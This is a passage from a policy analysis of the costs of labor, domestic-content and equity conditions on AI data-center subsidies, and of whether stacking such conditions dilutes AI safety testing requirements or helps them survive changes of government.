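Workers on the Energy Department's projects earned about $68 an hour including benefits in November 2025, roughly 40 percent more than the construction average. Jones and Peck attribute this to the Davis-Bacon Act, but the comparison doesn't adjust for the mix of trades. The first projects were largely energy upgrades to buildings, which employ many electricians and plumbers. Those trades earn more than average on private jobs too. The act's effect also depends on location. In parts of Texas, the prevailing rate for a laborer is $7.25 an hour, the same as the federal minimum wage, so the rule may change nothing there. In San Diego, the lowest rate is $21.85 plus $7.15 in benefits.

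The Illinois Economic Policy Institute (ILEPI 2023) studied several states that repealed their prevailing wage laws between 2015 and 2018. After repeal, the death rate on construction sites was 14 percent higher, and productivity grew 1 percent more slowly. The first figure is less certain than it looks, because deaths are rare enough that a few accidents can move a state's rate. Still, it suggests that the laws did more than move money from taxpayers to workers.

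Training has also grown. To earn the larger clean-power tax credit of 2022, builders must give apprentices at least 15 percent of the work. In the two years after Congress passed the credit, the number of registered construction apprentices grew more than six times as much as in the two years before. Construction was also booming, so the credit probably doesn't explain all of the increase.

### Los Angeles housing under a labor agreement

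Project labor agreements cover more than pay. The best evidence on their cost comes from Los Angeles, where voters approved a $1.2 billion bond, Proposition HHH, in November 2016 to build up to 10,000 apartments, mainly for homeless people. In 2018 the city added an agreement that required developments of 65 or more units to use a mostly union workforce.

Ward's *The Effects of Project Labor Agreements on the Production of Affordable Housing* (RAND, 2021) concluded that Los Angeles's project labor agreement reduced the amount of housing the city could fund. The city had 7,305 apartments in the works, and Ward estimated that it could have funded about 800 more without the agreement, according to HeySoCal's *RAND reports LA labor agreement lowers amount of homeless housing* (2021). Some of the loss came from how developers responded. They could avoid the agreement by building 64 units, which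 gave them a reason to put fewer apartments on a site.

The 2021 study had to use estimated costs. Ward repeated it in 2024 with the actual costs of finished buildings, and the gap grew. *Construction Costs Up*, from California YIMBY, a group that campaigns for more housing, reports that the agreement added 21 percent, or $92,700 per apartment, and that covered projects took eight months longer on average. *Evaluating the Impact of Project Labor Agreements* (2026) also used actual costs from the same bond program but found no statistically significant effect. The two studies must differ in which projects they compare or how they adjust for size and complexity. That adjustment matters a good deal because every covered project had at least 65 units.

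Higher wages are unlikely to explain all of the 21 percent increase, because if labor were 23 percent of the cost, wages would have had to almost double. Labor may be a larger share of the cost of apartments, but some of the increase probably came from having fewer contractors willing to bid and from the extra eight months. By contrast, Nayak found that in a database of 20,000 construction projects, union contractors were about 4 percent more cost-efficient and had fewer delays caused by shortages of skilled workers. But that comparison includes companies that chose union labor because it suited the job, whereas the Los Angeles agreement required it for every large project.

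### Buying American

*The Increasing Cost of Buying American* (Bombardini, Gonzalez-Lira and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the Buy American Act's restrictions on final goods created up to 100,000 jobs, at a cost of $111,500 to $137,700 each, or about $11 billion to $14 billion for 100,000 jobs. The researchers used federal contract records to measure how much government purchases raise employment, then built a model of the economy, with trade barriers and a government sector, to calculate what would happen without the restrictions.

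The government is raising the minimum share of domestic parts that a product must contain to count as American, and the share will reach 75 percent in 2029, according to Marginal Revolution's *Why “Buy American” is not such a great idea* (2024). Bombardini and colleagues estimate that each job created by the tighter rules will cost $154,000 to $237,800. Marginal Revolution attributes this to the higher threshold protecting more industries that spend their money on machinery instead of workers. Chip factories are an extreme case, so a domestic chip rule would probably cost even more per job.

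The study uses a model to estimate how many jobs would exist without the act, since nobody can observe that number. An earlier estimate from the Peterson Institute, a research group that favors open trade, put the cost at more than $250,000 a job, according to econlife (2020). Both figures measure the rule's value in jobs, which suits most federal purchases better than it suits AI chips. A government that wants American chips because a blockade of Taiwan could cut off supply is buying a kind of insurance, and neither estimate includes the value of that insurance. However, Bombardini and colleagues find little evidence that the act works as industrial policy, which is closer to the purpose of the chip rules.

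### Food aid on American ships

US food aid shows that domestic rules can cause delays as well as raise costs. For decades the law has required the government to buy most of this food from American farmers and send at least half of it on American ships. The main goal is to feed people in an emergency, while these conditions support farming and shipping.

In 2009 the U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO) compared food aid shipped from the United States with food bought near the people who needed it. Local and regional purchases cost 34 percent less in sub-Saharan Africa and 29 percent less in Asia. Deliveries from the United States to ten African countries took 147 days on average, compared with 35 days for food bought in the same country and 41 for food bought elsewhere in the region. GAO also warned that local suppliers can be unreliable and that buying locally can drive up food prices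 in poor markets.

GAO's *Cargo Preference Increases Food Aid Shipping Costs* (2015) found that the shipping rule alone raised the cost of shipping food aid by 23 percent, or $107 million, between April 2011 and September 2014. The rule is meant to keep enough American ships and sailors available for a war, but GAO could not tell how much it contributed to that.

This analogy is useful for AI because the rule itself causes the delay. Grain from Kansas has to cross an ocean, however efficient the officials are. A data center required to use chips from a US factory would face a similar delay if the factory had no spare capacity. But a data center's owner can order chips in advance, whereas hungry people cannot wait five months, so a rule announced years ahead would do less damage.

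### Bid preferences and hiring rules

California gives small businesses a 5 percent advantage when they bid on state-funded road projects but not on federally funded ones. As under the Buy American Act, the adjustment is used only to compare bids. *Are Bid Preferences Benign?* (Marion 2007) compared the two kinds of project and found that the preference raised the state's costs by 3.8 percent. That is a large effect for a preference that changes the winner only in close contests. Marion attributes it to large, low-cost firms that stopped bidding on projects where they were at a disadvantage.

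In 1996 California banned preferences for firms owned by women and minorities on state-funded contracts, but not on federally funded ones. A second study, *How Costly Is Affirmative Action?* (Marion 2009), found that prices on the state contracts then fell by 5.6 percent relative to the federal ones. Iowa found no savings when it dropped a similar federal rule along with two others, so the cost may depend on how many qualified firms a state has. The studies measure what the government paid, not whether the favored firms grew and became more competitive, which is the usual argument for these preferences.

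The evidence on benefits is better for hiring rules. Executive Order 11246, in force from 1965 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025, required larger federal contractors to set goals for employing minorities and women and to try to meet them. Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, followed workplaces from 1978 to 2004 as their employers became contractors at different times. In the five years after a workplace first came under the rule, the Black share of its employees rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points.

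The share kept rising at a similar pace after an employer stopped being a contractor and the rule no longer applied to it. Miller argues that the rule had led employers to improve how they screened applicants, and that they kept the improvements. This is some of the strongest evidence that a side condition can change an organization permanently. But it comes from employers that left federal contracting while the order still bound many others, so it does not prove that the gains will last now that the order is gone for everyone. Companies also choose whether to seek federal contracts, and one that was already planning to hire more widely might have been more willing to seek them.

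An equity condition may also do little to change the workforce. The Energy Department based 20 percent of each application's score on labor and community commitments, yet women accounted for only 2.6 percent of the recorded hours or jobs on its construction projects in January 2025 and 1.9 percent that November. By November, the administration had dropped its predecessor's equity policies.

### A $1 billion data center

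Suppose a developer of a $1 billion data center is subject to a wage rule, a bid preference and a domestic chip rule. The assumptions below are rough, and readers can replace any they disagree with.

- **Budget.** The developer spends $600 million on computing equipment, including $500 million on imported AI chips. The other $400 million pays for the building, power and cooling.
- **Construction labor.** This is 23 percent of the $400 million, or $92 million. The true figure may be lower, because generators and transformers are expensive to buy and fairly quick to install.
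- **Wage premium.** In the low case, local contractors already pay the prevailing rate, so the premium is zero. In the high case it is 40 percent, the raw gap on the Energy Department's projects, and nothing offsets it.
- **Compliance.** The low case is two payroll specialists for two years at $125,000 a year each. The high case uses Marginal Revolution's guess that compliance costs as much as the premium.
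- **Bid preference.** Marion's two estimates, 3.8 and 5.6 percent, apply to all $400 million of construction.
- **Domestic chips.** Lisa Su, the chief executive of the chip designer AMD, said in 2025 that chips from TSMC's Arizona factory cost between 5 and 20 percent more than those from Taiwan. In the low case a quarter of the chips are American at a 5 percent premium, and in the high case all of them are, at 20 percent.

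| Rule | Low case ($ million) | High case ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Wage premium | 0 | 36.8 |
| Wage compliance | 0.5 | 36.8 |
| Bid preference | 15.2 | 22.4 |
| Domestic chips | 6.3 | 100.0 |
| Total | 22.0 | 196.0 |
| Share of the $1 billion | 2.2 percent | 19.6 percent |

The chip rule accounts for about half of the high total, although it gets less attention than wages or child care. The wage premium is at most 3.7 percent of the budget because most of the money buys machines built elsewhere. Jones and Peck make the same point about large solar farms, where installation labor is under 5 percent of the cost. The estimated cost of the bid preference is probably too high in both cases, since small firms could not compete for the main contract on a project this size. A rule like Miller's would change little at the site itself because, at the ratio planned for Paducah, a $1 billion data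 center would have about six permanent employees.

The table leaves out the cost of delay. If the developer loses $10 million in profit for each month of delay, the eight extra months that Ward found in Los Angeles would cost $80 million, more than twice the highest wage premium. Waiting six months for American chips would cost $60 million on top of their higher price. These figures depend heavily on the assumed profit, and the loss could be much larger during a shortage of computing power.

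Under the same assumption, federal land would make up for the conditions in the low case if it let the developer open a little over two months sooner. In the high case, it would have to save almost 20 months.

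## What happens to a safety requirement placed among many others

A developer that decides federal land is worth the conditions will accept the safety terms along with the rest, but the rest can still weaken them. If officials score applications, every criterion they add leaves safety with a smaller share of the points. After the award, every duty they add takes up time at the company that must comply and the office that checks. Officials can largely fix the scoring problem by changing the rules of the competition, but they will find it harder to prevent or notice other duties taking attention away from safety.

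### Losing on points

Suppose two companies bid for the same subsidy, and officials rate each from 0 to 10 on a set of equally weighted criteria. Bidder A scores 2 on safety and 9 on everything else, while Bidder B scores 10 on safety and 7 on everything else.

| Criteria, including safety | A's total | B's total | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 24 | B |
| 4 | 29 | 31 | B |
| 5 | 38 | 38 | Tie |
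| 6 | 47 | 45 | A |
| 10 | 83 | 73 | A |

B leads by 8 points on safety and trails by 2 on each other criterion, so four other criteria cancel its lead. If an official adds a sixth criterion, say for apprenticeships, the company with the poor safety score wins the award, perhaps without anyone intending it.

The number of criteria matters here only because it sets the weight on safety. If safety carries a share *w* of the total, B wins when

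8*w* > 2(1 − *w*)

which means when *w* is above one fifth. Officials who fix safety at 25 percent could split the other 75 percent among fifty criteria, and B would still win.

A minimum safety score of 5 also solves the problem, because it disqualifies A however many criteria there are. But a bidder that only just meets the minimum can still beat a safer one. Suppose bidder C scores exactly 5 on safety and 9 on everything else. B beats C by 24 points to 23 when there are three criteria, but C wins when there are four or more. With many criteria, companies have little reason to exceed the minimum, so officials should set it at a level of safety they would accept from the winner.

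The example assumes that the careless company is better at everything else. If companies that test their models well also write better power and workforce plans, extra criteria would help them. US agencies often rank factors by importance instead of adding up points, but ranking can also dilute a requirement, as it did with the security plan at Oak Ridge.

### Why attention drifts toward what officials can count

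Passing a gate or winning on points gets a company the award, but problems can arise afterward. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains what can go wrong when one person has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. The result applies equally to a company with several contract duties.

Suppose a developer's staff will work 40 hours a week for a flat salary and divide the time as asked, spending 30 hours getting a data center running and 10 testing models. They would need at least $10 to work one extra hour, another $20 to work a second, and so on. The government can measure progress on the data center but not the quality of the testing, so it pays a bonus worth $50 for each hour spent on the data center.

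The staff now work 45 hours, because the forty-fifth hour costs them exactly $50. They spend all 45 on building the data center, including the 10 they previously spent on testing, because construction earns $50 an hour and testing earns nothing.

In general, if the bonuses are *a* for the data center and *b* for testing, and the staff spend *x* and *y* hours on them, they maximize

*ax* + *by* − *C*(*x* + *y*)

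where *C* is the cost of the total hours worked. Because that cost depends only on the total, every hour goes to whichever task pays more. If the government cannot measure testing, *b* is zero, and any positive *a* empties the testing budget. This is why Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when an employer has a good measure of one task. The more a badly measured task matters, the weaker the rewards should be for tasks that compete with it.

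The prediction is less stark if work on one task helps with another. If testing prevented failures that delayed the opening, a bonus for opening early would also encourage testing. Engineers who care about safety would also keep doing some testing without being paid for it. The model doesn't apply to a condition that officials never enforce, because a duty with no money at stake gives nobody a financial reason to neglect another task.

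Most conditions that governments attach to AI projects are easy to measure. Payroll records show wages, meters show power use, and invoices show where chips came from. Safety is harder to measure, partly because the worst failures are rare. Suppose a model gives dangerous help once in 100,000 requests. An evaluator who tries 10,000 requests has about a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong, yet a service that handles 10 million requests a day would give about 100 dangerous answers in that time. Counting reported problems doesn't solve this, since a developer that looks harder finds more of them and appears less safe. GSA's seven-day notice has a similar weakness.

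Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving easily measured tasks to one person and hard-to-measure tasks to another, so that strong rewards for the first kind don't draw time away from the second. This gives critics of stacking a reason to want separate programs, which Tinbergen's rule did not. But a single program could also separate the tasks, if the official who checks model testing has no construction deadline to meet.

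### Agencies with more than one job

Officials divide their attention too. Chun and Rainey's *Goal Ambiguity and Organizational Performance in U.S. Federal Agencies* (2005) found that agencies with more ambiguous goals generally received lower performance ratings from their employees. One kind of ambiguity in the study comes from having many goals with no clear order of priority. The ratings are employees' opinions, and some agencies may have vague goals because their work is difficult.

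Christopher Carrigan's *Structured to Fail?* (2017) finds that regulators with other duties performed worse on average than agencies that only regulate. His main case is the Minerals Management Service, which collected oil revenue for the government and regulated the safety of offshore drilling. Many people blamed that combination for the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, but Carrigan doubts this because separate parts of the agency handled revenue and safety. He gives more weight to the long-standing political demand for more drilling.

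The Commerce Department has a similar mix of duties. It promotes investment in chip factories and data centers and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Carrigan's case suggests that giving the center's evaluators their own office would not protect them if the president and Congress mainly want faster construction.

### Seventeen loan conditions a year

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments in financial trouble. Besides budget targets, it often sets structural conditions, which require changes to laws, policies or institutions. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Structural Conditionality in IMF-Supported Programs* (2007) covers 7,139 structural conditions in 216 programs approved between 1995 and 2004. The report is one of the few large records of what happens when a funder attaches many demands to one payment.

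Programs had about 17 structural conditions a year. The evaluators examined 43 programs closely and excluded conditions that a country had to meet before it got any money, since countries met those almost by definition.

| Type of condition | Met on time |
|---|---|
| All structural conditions | 54 percent |
| Within the IMF's main areas of expertise | 58 percent |
| Outside those areas | 43 percent |
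| Tax policy and administration | 64 percent |
| Privatization | 29 percent |
| Would bring lasting change by itself | 32 percent |
| Would change little or nothing by itself | 53 percent |

By comparison, countries met more than 80 percent of the IMF's numerical economic targets. That gap fits the multitask theory, but it may also exist because the finance ministries and central banks that negotiated the loans had more control over budgets and monetary policy than over privatization.

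The evaluators found no correlation between a program's number of conditions and the share met, contrary to what critics of stacking would expect. Compliance fell, however, as programs covered more sectors of the economy. The evaluators thought this was because economic officials could keep track of many conditions in their own areas but struggled to manage those that other ministries had to carry out. Romania had 46 conditions per program year, and its officials said that neither the number nor the detail was a problem. Its program was among the more successful of the 13 that the evaluators studied in depth.

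When a subsidy sets conditions on wages, power, chips and model testing, different groups may be responsible for meeting them. The company's construction managers can handle the wage rules and the building schedule, while a research team elsewhere, or another company, trains and tests the models.

The average may also hide poor compliance with the conditions that matter most. A government can meet fifteen easy conditions, miss the two most important ones, and still have a good compliance rate. The evaluators concluded from the 13 case studies that the growing number of conditions weakened officials' attention to the more critical reforms. Many of the extra conditions were added because donors wanted to monitor their own aid programs. The low figure for lasting changes is consistent with the evaluators' conclusion, although such changes are also harder to carry out.

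Countries met the IMF's two kinds of condition at nearly the same rate, even though the formal penalties differed. If a country missed a "performance criterion", the IMF's Executive Board had to grant a waiver before the next payment. Missing a "structural benchmark" did not stop payment automatically. Later reforms were about as common in sectors where countries had missed their conditions as in sectors where they had met them.

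### What happened when the IMF tried to cut

In 2000 the IMF told its staff to use fewer structural conditions, and in 2002 it limited them to measures critical to a program's goals, but programs still averaged about 17 a year. Donors and European Union members still wanted conditions to track their own projects, and some borrowing governments asked for conditions that would help them push reforms through at home. Internal reviewers sometimes proposed adding conditions but rarely suggested dropping any. The evaluators recommended a cap of four or five a year, but a majority of the board rejected it as too rigid. In their reply, IMF staff repeated the directors' earlier view that the number of conditions is "at best a crude metric" (IMF 2007).

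Kincaid (2018), in *Structural Conditionality in IMF-Supported Programs*, followed up on the evaluation. Between 2003–07 and 2010–17, the average number of conditions per completed loan review fell from 9.3 to 6.2, and the share met on time rose from 52 to 57 percent. But the IMF was also completing more reviews each year, and Kincaid found that the number of conditions per program per year had not changed. Much of the drop per review came from the IMF abolishing performance criteria. The IMF therefore never really tested whether asking for much less would have improved compliance.

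Borrowing governments differ from AI developers in ways that limit the comparison. A government in a financial crisis often has no other lender, and it may need parliament to pass a law before it can comply. A developer can order its staff to run a test right away, but it can also give up the subsidy.

### One goal and 110 requirements

If crowding were the main reason conditions fail, a rule with a single goal should do well. The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is such a rule. It protects sensitive military information on contractors' computers, so it is a security requirement rather than a safety requirement, and it has no wage or climate terms.

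GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) traces the history of the Pentagon's program for checking contractors' cybersecurity. Since 2016, the Pentagon has required contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information to meet 110 security requirements. Contractors vouched for their own compliance. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that contractors applied the requirements inconsistently, and Congress told the Pentagon to build a framework for improving their cybersecurity. The resulting program would require many contractors to pass an inspection by an accredited private firm every three years.

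The Pentagon launched the program in 2020 and simplified it in 2021 after contractors complained about cost and complexity. It finished the main regulation in October 2024 and began requiring self-assessments under the new system in November 2025. Outside inspections were to follow in November 2026, but the Pentagon suspended them on July 13, 2026, according to the Department of War's *About CMMC*. Contractors again assess themselves, with some checks by government staff. Seven years after the inspector general's finding, a rule with one goal had not reached the outside inspections that were meant to fix the problem.

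Officials gave cost as a main reason for suspending the Pentagon's CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements. The Pentagon estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on its type, and about three quarters of defense contractors are small businesses. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports that officials expected the inspections to drive many companies out of defense work. *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports a shortage of assessors.

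In December 2025 the program had 92 authorized inspection firms with 633 certified assessors, while about 80,000 contractors needed inspection, according to ExecutiveGov. To inspect each contractor once every three years, every firm would have had to finish about 290 inspections a year, or more than one each working day. The Pentagon planned to phase in the requirement, so demand would have started lower, but experts quoted in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) thought the program needed thousands of assessors when it had about 100.

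GAO had pointed out this risk in March 2026. Pentagon officials said they had not planned for it because the supply of assessors was outside their control, and they intended to waive the inspections if necessary. GAO warned that frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of the program. The Pentagon's own staff also needed training. The program office hoped that about 113,000 people, 70 percent of the staff who needed its introductory course, would take it within a year of the program's start. By September 2025, seven months after the course opened, 267 had finished it.

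An audit by the DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) examined how the program authorized inspection firms. It concluded that the department had not effectively carried out the checks meant to confirm that firms were eligible, according to Reuters' *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* (2026).

Defenders of the program think the Pentagon should repair it. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, Arrington (2026), a former chief information officer of the department, argues against loosening the standard. Two industry surveys give some support to this view, though the companies behind them have a commercial interest in the program (Kovacs, 2026, *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*). The Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and over half supported the pause, according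 to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Contractors who would have paid for the inspections had an obvious reason to support the pause. In October the reform task force set out short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

The Institute for Progress wanted the top level of this certification to be part of the baseline for its Special Compute Zones, but during the suspension Pentagon contracts may require only self-assessments at the two lower levels. The program's main critic inside the department, chief information officer Kirsten Davies, also wants less reliance on inspections at a single point in time. That criticism is stronger for AI models, since a developer can update a model many times while a three-year certificate is in force.

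### Testing rules inside federal agencies

Agencies that use AI also assess themselves, running the required tests and judging the results. In March 2024, OMB gave agencies until December 1 to test AI systems that could affect people's rights or safety, or stop using them. OMB replaced that memo in April 2025 and gave agencies another year to meet the new version of the requirements, which covers "high-impact" systems. Both memos let an agency's chief AI officer waive a required practice for a particular system after explaining why in writing.

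Because the rules and deadlines have changed, auditors have only a short record of whether the testing took place. Agencies struggled with an earlier and much simpler duty, a 2020 executive order that required them to list their uses of AI. In December 2023 GAO reported that 20 of the 23 agencies it reviewed had done so, but 15 of those lists contained incomplete or inaccurate information. Agencies that could not reliably list their AI systems were poorly placed to show that they had tested the risky ones. However, a missing entry proves only poor recordkeeping, since an agency may test a system carefully without listing it properly.

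### Number, measurement or enforcement

Of the three possible explanations for failure, the number of conditions is the weakest on its own. The Pentagon's rule had a single goal and did badly, while IMF borrowers with long lists of conditions did about as well as those with short ones. Results in the IMF programs did depend on how many different parts of a government had to act.

The number of conditions may still matter because it affects enforcement. Suppose a funder promises to stop payment whenever a recipient misses any condition, and recipients meet each condition 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. With 5 conditions, 59 percent of recipients would meet them all, but with 17 conditions, only about 17 percent would. A funder that wants its program to continue will therefore start forgiving misses, and recipients will learn that it does. The IMF's waivers fit this pattern,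 and several of its directors told Kincaid that staff still recommended completing reviews when a supposedly critical measure was late. A missed safety condition is easier to forgive when it is on a long list, unless the contract specifies in advance that missing it stops payment.

Measurability helps explain why some conditions, such as the IMF's numerical targets, had high compliance, but it does not ensure compliance by itself. An inspector can check most of the Pentagon's 110 requirements much more easily than the safety of an AI model, yet contractors failed to apply them consistently while they graded themselves.

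Weak enforcement is the explanation that fits both cases, if enforcement includes the will to act as well as the staff to check. The IMF had economists reviewing every program but kept paying many governments that missed conditions. The Pentagon could refuse a contract to any company without the right certificate, but it did not have enough inspectors to issue the certificates. The two cases differ in many other ways, so they cannot establish how much each factor contributes. The chip program's office, by contrast, had people who could negotiate its security terms, though the negotiations took a long time.

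An AI program would need far fewer inspections than the Pentagon, because few companies train the most capable models. The inspections would be harder, but tripling the budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would cost only $30 million more a year, or 0.03 percent of the private investment planned at Paducah. Money alone would not produce evaluators quickly, though. Five years after the Pentagon set up its certification program, it had 633 assessors, and their work is much better understood than testing an AI model.

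## Does bundling help safety rules survive a change of government?

A safety condition that officials enforce well can still disappear when a new government takes office. Some defenders of bundling think extra goals protect against this, because every group that gains from a program will help pass it and later defend it. They expect unions to fight for the wage terms and universities to fight for the computing time, and the testing requirement to survive along with them. Critics think a safety rule packaged with equity or climate goals comes to look like one party's agenda, so the other party removes the whole package when it wins.

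### Trading votes

Legislators often support a measure they mildly dislike in return for votes on one they care about, a practice political scientists call logrolling. Suppose three equal blocs vote on a safety rule and a public computing program. The invented numbers show how much each bloc gains or loses.

| Bloc | Safety rule | Public computing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety advocates | +5 | −2 | +3 |
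| Equity advocates | −2 | +5 | +3 |
| Opponents of both | −2 | −2 | −4 |

Each measure loses on its own by two blocs to one, but a combined bill passes by two to one. The trade works only if each partner gains more from its own measure than it loses from the other. If the equity advocates lost 6 points from the safety rule instead of 2, they would vote against the combined bill.

The trade may also fail after both measures become law, because the opponents can then propose repealing only the safety rule. The opponents and the equity advocates each gain 2 points from repeal, so it passes. Bundling therefore protects the safety rule only if the partners keep their bargain in later votes, or if something forces the next government to keep or drop the whole package. An executive order does not force that choice, because a president can rewrite it line by line.

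### The October 2023 order

President Biden's order of October 30, 2023 on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI set eight priorities, including safety, competition, workers' interests, civil rights and privacy. Its strictest safety requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense. Developers had to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including its safety test results and how they protected its weights.

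President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office. Three days later he told officials to review what agencies had done under it.

| Part of the order | Legal basis | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' reports on large models | The order, using the 1950 law | Ended; a proposed rule for quarterly reports was still unfinished |
| Agencies' tests of their own risky AI | OMB memo, under laws of 2020 and 2022 | OMB rewrote the memo in April 2025 and kept a testing duty |
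| Free computing time for researchers | NSF's general powers | Continued and grew |
| Standards and model evaluations | Commerce Department's general powers | Continued under new names, with less money and openness than its British counterpart |
| Equity and worker protections | Mostly the order | Mostly ended |

Parts of the order survived its revocation, although the critics' claim implies that all of it would fall together. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (2026) reports that the research computing program, NAIRR, gained a new operations center in September 2026 to coordinate its partners and train users. Universities and technology companies clearly benefited from NAIRR. The reporting duty gave a few large developers extra work and spread its benefits thinly across the public, so it had no comparable group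 to defend it. The labor and civil rights groups that supported other parts of the order had no vote on its revocation.

A separate order on safety might not have lasted either. President Trump revoked 77 other Biden actions on the same day, including a narrow order on prescription drug prices.

### New names for the AI Safety Institute

The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute days after the 2023 order and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2024, NIST announced that the institute had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for joint research on evaluating models and reducing their risks.

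The best evidence for the critics comes from March 2025, when NIST sent new instructions to the institute's outside partners. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’* reports that the instructions no longer listed "AI safety," "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills expected of members, and instead gave priority to "reducing ideological bias." NIST also dropped references to labeling AI-made content and tracing its origin. Officials removed safety and fairness together, as one would expect if they saw both as their opponents' vocabulary.

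The institute's work changed less than the language used to describe it. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that officials were considering that name in May 2025 and that a draft press release gave the center largely the same responsibilities as before. The final name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, left out safety, but ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* lists evaluating models with defense and intelligence agencies among its tasks. Another task is guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said people wanted somewhere to ask "Is this a safe model?", and promised not to regulate.

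NIST's consortium of outside partners followed a similar path. It started in 2024 with about 200 members and grew to about 280, although FedScoop found it unclear what the group had been doing. In May 2026 NIST removed "Safety" from the consortium's name, saying the change reflects "newly expanded goals", which include AI innovation and adoption (The National, 2026). But ANSI (2026), the American standards body, lists chemical and biological security and "Bias Effects" among the consortium's task groups, so some work on bias survived under a technical title.

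In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would no longer work on bias or disinformation, according to Fortune (2025). A center-left government made that change, so Republican hostility to equity programs cannot be the only reason governments narrow the work of safety institutes.

The Trump administration also objected to AI regulation itself. In a Paris speech that month, Vice President JD Vance called for rules that would not strangle AI and, separately, for AI free of "ideological bias", according to *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*. Removing the equity goals from the 2023 order would have addressed only the complaint about bias.

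The American center has since weakened, but bundling does not explain why. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts its funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's and below Third Way's figure of $15 million. In April a new director lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The center has stopped publishing its research, and officials have renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials said the administration had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will lead to political interference with the findings, while others hope it will bring the center more attention and money. The administration had dropped the 2023 order's equity and worker goals long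 before then.

President Trump later revived part of the safety goal without the rest of the package, first in his June 2026 order on early government access to models. In September he asked companies to sign a voluntary safety pact and to practice "tremendous self-policing". The administration has not said how it will check whether they do. After a series of alarming incidents, a Republican government was willing to ask for some of what the 2023 order had required, but not to make it mandatory.

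### CalCompute in two California bills

California state senator Scott Wiener included CalCompute, a proposed publicly owned cloud for researchers and startups, in two AI safety bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, in 2025.

SB 1047 and SB 53 set very different safety duties. SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety plans before training a model, build in a way to shut it down, and submit to outside audits. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a state oversight board. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a floor analysis, calls SB 53's approach "extremely light-touch". Developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and earn over $500 million a year must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, but the state sets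 no standard that the plan must meet. They must also publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days.

SB 53 began as a bill to support public computing through CalCompute and protect whistleblowers. In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener added the transparency rules, which put safety duties on developers. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* credits the recommendations of a working group that Newsom had convened after his veto.

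In his veto message on SB 1047, Newsom objected that the bill's safety rules lacked an empirical basis. CalCompute was in both that bill and the one he later signed, so it cannot explain the different outcomes. The likelier reason is that the second bill's safety rules were much milder.

CalCompute may still have won support in the Legislature. In a joint letter, the Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of SB 53, and a coalition of technology equity groups cited the computing program as one reason they supported the bill. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, objected to the definition of catastrophic risk, the cost threshold and the paperwork, but the floor analysis quotes no complaint from it about CalCompute. In *If California actually wants to lead on AI*, a January 2025 CalMatters commentary, Natalie Foster of the Economic Security Project wrote that "many people overlooked"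 CalCompute in the first bill.

This is evidence that CalCompute attracted allies, but not that it changed the outcome. Democrats held large majorities in both houses and could pass either bill without Republican votes. Showing that CalCompute mattered would require finding legislators who opposed the safety rules but voted yes because of the computing program.

### What CalCompute's supporters received

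The new law set up a 14-member consortium to design CalCompute, according to the statute's text on CounselStack. Labor organizations get three seats, and ethicists, consumer advocates and other public interest groups get three more. Universities and national laboratories get four, as do technical experts. The consortium must try to place the computers within the University of California, recommend who may use them, and consider how to give work to current public employees and create "equitable pathways" into technology jobs. CalCompute is thus a small example of stacking, though the law does not yet require its users to test their models.

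None of this takes effect until the Legislature provides money. The agency in charge estimated that planning would cost $2.5 million, but the state left CalCompute out of its budget in a May 2026 review. The official consortium cannot form without that money, according to the UC CalCompute Coalition, which is lobbying for it. Supporters began to look elsewhere for money, and one group asked donors on the funding site Manifund to pay for writing the report the law requires.

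An independent group then organized its own consortium with the agency's approval. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026) reports that the consortium includes researchers from seven California universities and plans to publish by January 1, 2027, which is also the statutory deadline. The State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* lists no report yet. The University of California, the law's preferred host, is considering its own AI network but has made no formal proposal, according to inewsource's *Why CA universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026).

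The safety rules did not depend on that money and took effect in January 2026. The equity groups got a promise that the Legislature has not funded, so they may ask for money up front the next time someone offers them a similar bargain.

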